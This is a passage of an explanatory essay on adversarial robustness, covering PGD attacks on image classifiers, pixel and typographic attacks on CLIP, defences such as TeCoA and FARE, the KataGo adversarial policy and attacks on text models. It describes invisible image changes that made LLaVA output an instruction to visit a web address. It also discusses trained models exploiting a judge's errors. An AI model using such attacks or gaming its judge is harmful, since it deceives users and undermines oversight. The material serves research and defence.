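ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The model's accuracy is acc₁ on the standard test pictures and acc₂ on the new ones. The function β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach on the new pictures. The model's effective robustness, ρ, is acc₂ minus β(acc₁).

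To estimate β, they took 78 models trained in the standard way on ImageNet alone, converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a straight line. On that scale, a step from 98% to 99% is larger than a step from 50% to 51%. Suppose the line predicts 68% accuracy on the new pictures for a model that scores 80% on ImageNet. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on the new pictures then has an effective robustness of 7 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of zero if the line predicts 76% for it.

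The line fitted almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. Better architectures mostly moved models along the line rather than above it. Extra training data was the main exception, but its effect was small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on Instagram pictures had about 1.5. Of two networks that used Google's 300 million pictures, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2. The 1.1-point gain reduced that model's loss of accuracy on the new photographs from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5.

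Extra data helped much more on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where effective robustness reached 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the Instagram collection may contain such renditions. If it does, the networks could have scored well because they had trained on similar images, without being much more robust.

Dataset size alone also seems a poor explanation. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the full set, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. They suggested that variety or label quality might matter more, or that extra images help only once a dataset is very large.

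### Attacks on the largest undefended classifiers

Taori and colleagues also attacked most of the models with 100 steps of PGD at four budgets: 0.5/255 and 2/255 in ℓ∞, and 0.1 and 0.5 in ℓ2. The accuracies in the table are averages over the four attacks. ResNeXt-101 is a 101-layer convolutional network, and AlexNet is a much smaller one from 2012.

| Network | Training pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under attack (%) |
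|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 24.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 79.3 | 25.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, with hashtags as labels | 82.7 | 30.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, with labels from another network | 84.3 | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, widened to 829 million weights | Instagram, with hashtags as labels | 85.4 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, with random noise added | 73.0 | 43.9 |
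| ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | ImageNet | 62.4 | about 60 |

These averages make undefended networks look more robust than they are at standard budgets. A network with 79% clean accuracy would average about 20% if it kept its full accuracy under the mildest attack and fell to zero under the other three. RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, twice the larger ℓ∞ budget used here.

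In the best-controlled comparison, between the first two ResNeXt-101 networks, training on nearly a thousand times as much data raised the average by 5 points. The third ResNeXt-101 had the same architecture and was also trained on Instagram pictures, but it scored slightly lower than the one trained only on ImageNet. The widest Instagram network scored the same as AlexNet, although its clean accuracy was 29 points higher. Adding random noise to the ordinary training pictures helped far more than training on any of the large collections.

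Among models with extra data or some robustness measure, robustness to attack was also almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (correlation −0.05). Barak used plots from this study in the 2022 exchange with Branwen, and the attack results support his distinction between natural shifts and attacks.

The two kinds of robustness did overlap in one test, which used short runs of video frames that look alike to people. A classifier passed only if it labelled every frame in the run correctly, so the test checks small natural changes for a failure, much as an attacker searches artificial ones. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained models beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still did 8.5 points worse on average than the plain ResNet-50.

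Google's most accurate classifier at the time looked more promising. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a network, the teacher, on ImageNet and used it to label pictures from Google's collection of 300 million. A larger network, the student, then learned from both sets, while random changes to the pictures and to its own connections made the task harder. Each student became the teacher for the next round, and the student from the third round reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.5% for the same architecture trained without the extra pictures.

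Its accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult unaltered photographs, was 83.7%, compared with 49.6% without the extra pictures. Part of that gain arises because the set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that for models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On that trend, the 2.9-point gain on ImageNet would account for at least 23 of the 34 points gained on ImageNet-A.

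The gains under attack were smaller. The extra data raised accuracy by 11 points against the one-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 2 colour steps, and from 1.1% to 4.4% against ten steps of PGD with a budget of 16. Xie and colleagues warned against comparing these figures with those in other papers, because their network took images of 800 by 800 pixels. Such an image has nearly 13 times as many colour values as one of 224 by 224, so an attacker can combine many more small changes.

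Ten attack steps may also be too few. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, attacked four networks trained on Instagram hashtags and one trained only on ImageNet. The attack could change each colour value by up to 6% of the largest colour value in the picture, or about 15/255 for a picture containing pure white. The table also includes an adversarially trained 152-layer network for comparison.

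| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | 50-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 82.2 | 34.4 | 0.1 |
| Twice as wide, Instagram | 84.2 | 40.7 | 0.3 |
| Four times as wide, Instagram | 85.1 | 30.6 | 0.1 |
| Six times as wide, Instagram | 85.4 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 65.3 | 55.7 | 47.9 |

Under a ten-step attack, the Instagram networks seemed to gain 30 to 41 points of robust accuracy from data alone, but the gain vanished when the attack ran for 50 steps. The extra data made adversarial examples slower to find but did not remove them. The 4.4% that Xie and colleagues measured under a ten-step attack would probably also have shrunk with more steps.

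Orhan also ran a test that doesn't depend on robust accuracy, changing the pixels of an ordinary picture until one of the network's last internal units responded as strongly as possible. In adversarially trained networks, this produces visible patterns that are meaningful to people. In the largest Instagram network, the pictures looked almost unchanged, so tiny, meaningless changes could still drive its internal units to extremes.

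The extra data made the networks rely more on shape and less on texture. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the ImageNet network classified it by shape in 26% of cases, the largest Instagram network in 43%, and people in 96%. This shift towards human judgement did not make the networks resistant to adversarial attacks.

### Learning from captions

CLIP differed from these classifiers in the kind of data it learned from as well as the amount. One network, the image encoder φ, turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and another, the text encoder ψ, turns text into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced CLIP, describes training both networks on 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet. Training moves each picture's vector closer to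 the vector of its own text and further from the vectors of other texts.

To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP chooses the caption whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the picture's:

label = the k that maximises cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

Here tₖ is the caption for class k, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This method is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. Changing the list of captions is enough to give it a new task.

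The paper reported that zero-shot CLIP was "much more robust" to natural distribution shifts than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy, and that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a shifted test set. The Google model that Taori and colleagues tested closed about 13% of the gap on ImageNetV2. The two figures come from different test sets, but nothing in the earlier study suggested that a model could gain so much on several kinds of shift at once.

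There were good reasons to hope CLIP would also resist attacks. An ImageNet classifier can learn patterns that predict ImageNet's labels but mean little elsewhere, and Ilyas and colleagues had traced adversarial examples to fragile patterns of this kind. Zero-shot CLIP never trains on ImageNet's labels, so it has less opportunity to learn that dataset's quirks. It also links images to a huge vocabulary instead of a thousand fixed categories.

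CLIP's internal representations also seemed encouraging. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) described neurons in CLIP that responded to the same concept whether a picture showed it literally, symbolically or conceptually. This looked closer to recognizing concepts than to matching textures.

However, a fragile pattern can also be common across the web. If faint pixel patterns help match pictures with their text, CLIP's training rewards it for using them and never tests what happens when someone alters them. CLIP could have succeeded on sketches and unusual photographs because it had seen many such pictures, as Taori and colleagues suspected of the Instagram models.

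### Pixel attacks on CLIP

The first attacks on CLIP appeared in January 2021, within about a week of its release. *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, by Fort, used CLIP to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, and it got 87.37% right without any training on them. Fort then chose a wrong caption, computed how each pixel affected the caption's probability, and repeatedly adjusted the picture to increase that probability. Fewer than 100 steps were typically enough to raise it above 90%, with little visible change to the picture.

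Unlike ordinary classifiers, CLIP allows the classes to be reworded after an attack. Fort altered images using one list of class names and then had CLIP classify them using another. CLIP classified an airplane altered to match "frog" as "toad" too. It matched another airplane, altered to match "deer", to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although attacks transferred to such long descriptions less often.

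Fort concluded that an altered picture looks to CLIP like the new class in general, not just like one label for it. This is plausible because "frog" and "toad" have similar vectors in CLIP, so an attack that moves a picture's vector towards one usually moves it towards the other. Rewording the captions therefore offers little protection. Although CLIP had learned sensible relations between words, a small change to the pixels could still move a picture's vector close to the wrong group of words.

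Fort's posts present examples and typical results without a fixed perturbation budget, so they are better evidence that the vulnerability exists than of how severe it is. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao and colleagues, 2022) confirmed on ImageNet and 15 other datasets that changes too small to see greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) called the original CLIP model "completely non-robust".

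Developers often reuse CLIP's image encoder, so the same weakness affects other systems. LLaVA, for example, connects the encoder to a language model that answers questions about pictures. On VQAv2, a standard question set, LLaVA scored 74.5% with unaltered pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced this to 2.9% with changes of at most 2/255, and to 0.0% with changes of at most 4/255.

They could also control LLaVA's output. After they made an invisible change to a photograph of a busy street, LLaVA produced an instruction to visit a web address instead of a description. Someone could share such a picture online to deceive anyone who asked LLaVA about it. Hu, Gu and colleagues showed in *As firm as their foundations* that an attacker can use the public CLIP model to fool various systems built on it. Pretraining on web data helps these systems but also gives them the same weaknesses.

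### An apple labelled "iPod"

In March 2021, OpenAI's researchers described a different way to fool CLIP, which they called a typographic attack. When they stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attack requires no gradients, access to the model or equipment beyond pen and paper.

Learning to read would do little to help an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which assigns one of a thousand labels to photographs that mostly don't have the label written on them. CLIP learned from pictures with accompanying text, and words on signs, packaging and posters often help to predict that text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* traces CLIP's vulnerability to misleading written words to neurons that respond both to words and to the things they name. Those neurons may help explain how CLIP recognises unusual renditions of a concept, so the same ability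 that helps with natural shifts also makes CLIP easier to attack.

In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort measured how well CLIP reads by pasting handwritten class names onto all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. With the correct name on each picture, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A wrong name usually changed CLIP's answer to that name.

Writing the correct label on a picture did not protect it from pixel attacks, even though the label gives CLIP a second and very strong clue. Fort made CLIP assign a different class to a picture of a bird with the word "bird" on it by changing pixels too slightly to notice. A new sticker could change the answer again, and another pixel attack could then undo the sticker's effect. Fort repeated this several times, and the answers did not become more stable.

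Fort also tested attacks limited to part of the picture. In one example, a sticker reading "deer" covered part of a picture of a bird, and the attack aimed for "automobile". The attack raised the probability of "automobile" to 98% when it could change every pixel and 96% when it could change only those outside the sticker. Attacks that could change only the sticker often failed with the same budget. CLIP's reading of text may therefore be less fragile than its recognition of objects, though Fort noted that the sticker's small area could also explain the difference.

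Typographic attacks are weaker evidence of a fault than pixel attacks. A person can see the note on the apple, and the picture does contain the word "iPod". CLIP also has to choose from a fixed list of captions, and it's possible that none of them mentions a note. Captions that describe the scene more fully, including the piece of paper, greatly reduce these errors. Fort did not count the stickers as traditional adversarial attacks.

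Still, few people would call an apple labelled "iPod" an iPod. If a system uses CLIP to identify objects, the error matters whatever its cause. It also differs from most errors found in ImageNet classifiers, because it became possible only when a model learned to read text in images. Larger and more varied data helped CLIP with some unfamiliar pictures but also added a way to mislead it.

### What adversarial fine-tuning recovers

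CLIP did become more robust when researchers trained it to resist attacks. Training such a large model adversarially from the beginning is expensive, so they usually fine-tune it, which means continuing the training of a finished model for a short time. Mao and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures afresh at each step and trained CLIP to match the altered pictures with the captions of their correct classes. Their method, TeCoA, minimises the usual classification loss on an altered picture z:

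L = −log( exp(f_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(z)) ), where fₖ(z) = cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))

Here y is the correct class. This method raised average accuracy under attack across ImageNet and the 15 other datasets by more than 31 points at a budget of 1/255, so robustness learned on ImageNet carried over to tasks that CLIP had not trained on. Mao and colleagues also tried freezing the model's weights and learning a small addition to its input. Fine-tuning the weights worked better when training used the captions, while the learned addition worked better without them.

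Fine-tuning with TeCoA made CLIP more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues attributed much of the drop in accuracy to TeCoA's use of ImageNet's thousand captions. The loss function rewards correct choices among those captions but doesn't preserve the picture's relation to any other text, so fine-tuning can damage what CLIP learned about everything else. The loss function also doesn't constrain the length of the picture's vector, because it uses the cosine, which depends only on direction. Systems such as LLaVA use the vector's length as well as its direction, and they work poorly if the length changes.

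Their alternative, FARE, uses neither captions nor labels. It keeps a copy of the original image encoder and trains the new one to give every altered picture nearly the same vector that the original gives the unaltered picture:

L = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. The maximum is taken over a set of images that includes the unaltered one, so a small loss also means that the two encoders produce similar embeddings for ordinary images. The new encoder can therefore replace the original in LLaVA without any retraining of the language model.

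A bound in the paper links this loss to classification. If two picture vectors are a distance r apart, their cosines with any caption vector differ by at most 2r divided by the length of either picture vector. Suppose φ₀(x) has length 10 and no permitted attack can move the new vector more than 0.5 away from it. Each cosine then changes by at most 0.1, so the top caption stays on top if its cosine was originally more than 0.2 above the next highest. Training only estimates the worst attack, using PGD, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the classification will withstand every permitted attack.

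The next table shows LLaVA's scores on VQAv2 with the original encoder and with four fine-tuned ones. The first column gives the budget used during fine-tuning.

| Image encoder | Unaltered pictures (%) | Attacked at 2/255 (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
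| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Fine-tuning with FARE at 4/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 6.2 points and raised it by 30.5 points under attack at the same budget. TeCoA brought about the same gain under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11.3 points. Across four captioning and question-answering tasks, FARE had a higher average than TeCoA on unaltered pictures in every comparison, and usually under attack too. With either encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, an attack at that budget still cut LLaVA's VQAv2 score by about half.

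Only the encoders fine-tuned at 4/255 fully resisted attempts to make LLaVA produce a specific message. Forcing one exact sentence is much harder than causing any wrong answer, so an attacker who can't make LLaVA output a fraudulent web link can still make most of its answers wrong.

Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, with ten steps of PGD for each picture, and used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. It still did far more against attacks than the original training on 400 million image-text pairs, because the original training did not reward the network for giving the same answer after an attack.

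Most of what the fine-tuned encoder had learned about images still came from its original training. Web-scale data can also help directly when a model is trained adversarially from the start, as Wang showed in 2024 with a giant transformer on ImageNet.

### Defences since 2024

Later work has tried to keep more of CLIP's original abilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warned in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial fine-tuning can overfit to its training set and weaken CLIP on other tasks. Their method, like FARE, uses the original model to guide fine-tuning.

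A newer attack may get past all three methods. Promptfoo's *Semantic Ensembles Fool CLIP*, an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, describes altering a picture so that it stops matching a range of descriptions of its subject, rather than just one, such as "a photo of a dog". According to the entry, such pictures fool encoders fine-tuned with TeCoA, FARE and the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The entry attributes this to training with a single caption format, which could explain the result for TeCoA but not for FARE, which doesn't use captions. Because the entry is a brief summary, it is better evidence that the defended encoders need wider testing than that they are no longer robust at a given budget.

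Other researchers leave CLIP's weights unchanged and defend each picture as it is classified. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), Xing, Zhao and Sebe described the original CLIP as "highly vulnerable". They observed that adversarial pictures are often "falsely stable", meaning that small further changes move their vectors less than expected. Their counterattack uses CLIP's own image encoder to find a small change that pushes the picture's vector away from its attacked position, and then classifies the result. This avoids the training computation that fine-tuning requires and the damage it can do to CLIP's other abilities.

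Such a defence has an advantage over an attacker who doesn't know about it, because it acts after the attack. An attacker who does know about it can look for an altered picture x′ that maximises the loss on T(x′), the picture after the counterattack, rather than on x′ itself. The gradient through T may take a lot of computation or be unreliable, but Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that treating a cleaning step as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient is often accurate enough. An attacker could also search for pictures that fool CLIP without being unusually stable, just as Gu and colleagues kept the redrawn copy close to the original when they attacked capsule networks.

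Earlier defences of this general kind have done poorly in such tests. The CIFAR-10 model of Kang and colleagues, for example, lost its apparent advantage once evaluators included images made against the underlying network. The counterattack also runs an optimisation while classifying, which RobustBench does not allow. High accuracy against ordinary PGD is therefore weak evidence that CLIP can defend itself. The evidence that the fine-tuned encoders are robust is stronger, because Schlarmann and colleagues attacked them with full knowledge of their weights and no test-time step interfered with the gradient.

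## What the record implies for the narrow-defect view

Like convolutional networks and vision transformers before it, CLIP resisted adversarial attacks only after researchers trained it to. That counts against the narrow-defect view, which gave reason to expect the vulnerability to fade as classifiers improved. But the view makes three claims: adversarial vulnerability is temporary, it is confined to machine perception, and it provides little evidence about whether AI systems learn what their builders intended. Experiments on image classifiers test the first claim directly but the other two only weakly.

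### A narrow flaw can last

Adversarial vulnerability could be limited in scope and still very hard to remove, as red-green colour blindness is. Colour blindness usually lasts for life, but it affects only one part of vision, and nobody takes it as a sign that a person misunderstands what a fire engine is.

How much the persistence of adversarial vulnerability should change someone's confidence in the rest of the narrow-defect view depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose an observer in 2017 thought it equally likely that adversarial examples were a limited flaw or a sign that networks generally learn the wrong thing. The observer gave ordinary progress a 60% chance of removing them if they were a limited flaw, and a 20% chance otherwise. The vulnerability then had a 40% chance of surviving if it was limited and an 80% chance if it was not, so its survival should lower the observer's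 confidence that it is limited from 50% to 33%. An observer who put both chances of removal at 20%, because even a limited flaw can be hard to remove, has no reason to change their confidence.

Experiments on image classifiers can't show whether the flaw is confined to perception, because those systems are all perceptual. Finding out requires attacks on systems that do something else, such as playing Go or judging text.

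People can accept all the measurements and still disagree about whether a network has learned what its builders intended, because the answer depends partly on what they intended. An undefended CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy has nearly learned to label ordinary photographs correctly, but its 0% robust accuracy shows that it has not learned to recognise a cat wherever a person would.

### The argument from persistence

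Undefended models were still failing in 2026. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels, the smallest with 21 million weights. Every attack pushed the score of every size below 1.6%. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attacked a version of LLaVA that joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model with 7 billion weights. Its average score for describing pictures, on a scale that can exceed 100, fell from 100.3 to 9.6 at an attack budget of 4/255. With an encoder fine-tuned using FARE at the same budget, the score fell from 87.6 to 55.0. The large language model did not make up for a fragile encoder, but training the encoder to resist attacks helped a great deal.

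FAR.AI built a broader argument on such failures in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It knew of no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. Researchers had broken image classifiers, language models, robot controllers and Go programs. FAR.AI considered the hopeful reply that these systems were not good enough yet, and that a human-level system would have representations as good as a person's and be no easier to fool.

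Its main evidence against this reply was the attack on KataGo. FAR.AI's researchers used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo to train an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo is already strongly superhuman when it examines 2,048 positions before a move, but a later version of the opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million. A Go player on the team learned to use the same strategy without computer help, and after a few games could often beat another strong program, Leela Zero.

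The Go result shows that great skill does not by itself make a system robust. It is less clear evidence that the flaw extends beyond perception, because KataGo's network is convolutional and processes the board as a grid, much as a classifier processes an image. A defender of the narrow-defect view could say that KataGo misperceives certain positions. But KataGo also searches through possible moves, and if the fault were only in its initial perception of the board, a very long search should have corrected it more often than it did.

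FAR.AI's claim that no system has withstood a serious attack also leaves out partial success. Adversarially trained networks kept most of their robustness under stricter tests, and later ones were more robust. "Broken" is a poor description of these networks, although an attacker can still fool them on many images.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI put more weight on timing in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024). Gleave counted 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without a solution, but noted that other problems had remained unsolved through a decade of research until more computation and data solved them. The question for safety was whether the first models capable of serious large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to simple attacks. In 2023 FAR.AI had put the chance of solving robustness before transformative AI at 20%, the chance of solving it afterwards at 45%, and the chance that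 nobody ever solves it at 35%. By "solved" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These are personal judgements, and the classifier results can't confirm them because preventing catastrophe is a very different goal from making classifiers robust.

FAR.AI had a further reason to care about flaws that look narrow. Many plans for making advanced AI safe train one model to win the approval of another, the judge. The problem, as Barak had described it to Branwen, is that the trained model learns to produce outputs the judge wrongly rates highly. FAR.AI expected worst-case robustness to keep lagging behind average performance, much as Steinhardt inferred from the forecasting contest. The judge's errors could then be very rare on ordinary outputs and still ruin the plan, because training would steer the model toward them. This argument doesn't require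 the judge to have learned a wholly wrong idea of good behaviour, so it still applies if the flaw is limited.

### Does adversarial training only patch the attack?

Robustness came mostly from training against a specified attack, which may not correct what a network has learned. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that such training is "merely patching symptoms" by teaching the network to rely less on certain features. If so, even a high score on RobustBench would be poor evidence that a classifier has learned the intended concept of a cat.

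*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) supports the objection. It examines small changes that alter what people see but not the network's answer, the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples. For instance, erasing a short stroke can turn an 8 into a 3. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every picture within a certain distance of the original, so it can learn to keep answering "8" after the stroke is erased.

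Tramèr and colleagues made pictures whose class, according to human labellers, had changed even though the alterations stayed within the permitted budget. They tested leading adversarially trained networks and networks with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget could alter their answer. Since the correct answer had changed, the guarantee ensured a wrong one. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks less accurate on these pictures. The fault lies partly in the training rule, which uses a small distance in pixels as a substitute for looking the same to a person.

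Protection can also weaken quickly outside the training conditions. LLaVA's FARE encoder was trained against changes of up to 4/255. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, the average captioning score fell to 39.0 when the attack budget doubled to 8/255, and the harshest attack at that budget lowered it to 13.0. The original CLIP encoder scored 1.1 under the same attack, so some protection remained.

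Adversarial training, though, affects tasks without an attacker more than we would expect if it were only a patch. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that it made networks rely much more on shape. These networks did better than ordinary ones on silhouettes and on pictures with altered textures, without being trained for either.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found a similar side effect in a test of similarity judgements. People see a picture and two variants and pick the variant that looks closer to the original, and a model predicts their choice. Fine-tuning CLIP and DINO models against attacks at 4/255 improved their predictions on unaltered pictures as well as attacked ones. The fine-tuning did not teach the models to predict human choices, so the improvement is good evidence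 that fine-tuning moved their representations closer to human vision.

Adversarial training therefore changes more than a network's answers to one attack, but the network still learns the rule the designers wrote down, even where that rule differs from human judgement. This gives some support to the worry that AI systems learn what training measures instead of what people meant. It also suggests that a better rule would produce a better classifier, which is a reason to doubt that the vulnerability is a permanent feature of neural networks.

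### Were the networks too small?

Defenders of the narrow-defect view can reply, as Branwen did in 2022, that the networks were small. FAR.AI took a version of this reply seriously. KataGo has trouble with positions that require careful counting, so its losses might simply reflect incompetence, and a more competent system might not lose in the same way. On this view, machine learning had produced only an imitation of intelligence, and many of the problems would go away once real intelligence arrived.

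Experiments cannot rule out that networks far larger than any researchers have attacked would be robust, but they give little reason to expect it. At the standard perturbation budgets, robust accuracy for undefended networks is at or near zero at every size tested, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate. Extra size seems to help more once a network has a defence. The defence in *Dithering Defense* reduces a picture to a few colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Under the strongest attack in that comparison, it restored the smallest DINOv2 model's score to 72.0% and the largest one's to 88.9%. But the attack took no account of the defence, and many earlier defences looked strong until someone designed an attack for them.

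Another reply rests on evidence that larger networks process images more like people do. The commenter who called adversarial training a patch also complained that networks put too much weight on fine detail and too little on overall shape. Another commenter answered that this "was found to not be true at scale". The evidence was a vision transformer with 22 billion weights that Google researchers described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023).

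That answer comes from the test Orhan ran, in which each image's shape and texture conflict. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape. It was 87% for one version of the large transformer, 20% to 30% for most earlier models, and 96% for people. The transformer's mistakes also resembled human mistakes more closely than those of any earlier model in the comparison did.

The shift toward shape is real, and it weakens the claim that neural networks inevitably prefer texture. However, it is weak evidence about resistance to attacks, because nobody running a shape-bias test searches for a change that will fool the network. A classifier can follow shape on nearly every test picture and still give a confident wrong answer after tiny changes chosen with its gradients. Orhan's largest Instagram network relied more on shape than the ImageNet network did, yet a long enough attack defeated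 both. According to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), CLIP training raised shape bias by 7% and 12% in two architectures, but the original CLIP was still easy to attack.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared shape bias with resistance to adversarial attack across many ImageNet models. The most robust of the adversarially trained models relied on shape in about half of their decisions. Among the other models, shape bias and resistance to attack were not linked. So adversarial training tends to make a network rely more on shape, but a network that relies on shape for other reasons is not necessarily robust.

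It is also unclear how much of the large transformer's shape bias came from its size. The model had trained on about 4 billion images, and the first commenter suspected that researchers had been deliberately designing models to match people on this measure. If so, ordinary scaling might explain less of the bias.

### When the same changes fool people

If small changes can also fool people, vulnerability alone doesn't show that a classifier has the wrong concepts. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) supplied the best evidence for this reply in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, whose experiment *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cited in Christiano's favour. They used versions of ResNet-50 to alter pictures, then asked 119 online participants to sort them into nine animal categories after seeing each for a fifth of a second.

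Image changes made with an undefended network hardly affected people's answers, but those made with a network trained against attacks of up to 3 in the ℓ2 norm affected them strongly. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target animal within the same budget did not have this effect.

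The result shows that human perception is less stable than most researchers had assumed. But the changes that fool undefended classifiers left people almost unaffected, so the result doesn't show that people share those classifiers' weakness. Changes also had to be about twice as large to alter people's answers as often as they altered those of a second adversarially trained network.

RobustBench's ImageNet budget of ℓ∞ 4/255 limits changes to a 224-by-224-pixel image to an ℓ2 size of at most 6.1. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, even changes made with the most effective network needed an ℓ2 budget of about 9 before people chose the target animal even 10% of the time. The large effects on people therefore came from changes several times bigger than those that fool ordinary classifiers, and they do not excuse the classifiers' failures on the benchmark.

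The changes probably drew a second animal into many of the pictures. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise, they could make people report a chosen animal about 70% of the time, though the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. If a picture of a dog now looks like a cat, a person who answers "cat" has not clearly made a mistake, just as some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their labels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that human vision is faulty.

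In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis also pointed to a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on handwritten digits. At large budgets, the attack on it began to make changes a person would recognise, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to leave a 7 or a 4. Davis took such results as a clue that better methods, perhaps with more computation, may remove the problem.

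The evidence for that reading has gaps. The digit network still left some meaningless marks in its altered pictures, and Gaziv and colleagues tested only one network architecture. They did not claim that their networks find every small change that affects people, or that every change they find affects people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a robust network need not sort pictures as people do.

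Even if Davis is right that the flaw is removable, it may still matter for advanced AI. Davis shared FAR.AI's worry about a judge that is right on almost every ordinary case but has to guide an enormous search. A classifier that resists small changes to photographs is evidence that careful training can correct some errors of this kind, but it doesn't test how a judge would hold up in a search without a fixed budget.

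### Text models and easy questions

Language models offer a test outside vision. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights by adding a short string of text to the input, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against one with about 12 billion weights, but on spam it was higher against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Adversarial training cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks within five rounds. Larger models kept more of this protection when the string moved from the end of the text to a point near the end,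 but no size reliably resisted a string at the beginning. These results closely resemble those for image classifiers, which makes it harder to defend the claim that the flaw is confined to perception. The match is not exact, because a person would notice the added string, whereas changes to an image can be too small to see. Defence also took less compute relative to attack as models grew, though attackers kept the advantage at every size studied.

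In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find simple, some with pictures and some without. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception questions than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues had built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, but no one altered a picture to mislead a model, so the 73% doesn't measure adversarial vulnerability or show that it is confined to vision. The errors are also hard to reconcile with the narrow-defect view, in which a system has more or less learned to see and fails only on images nobody meets in ordinary life. For example, several models failed a question that asks how many of the coffee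 mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.
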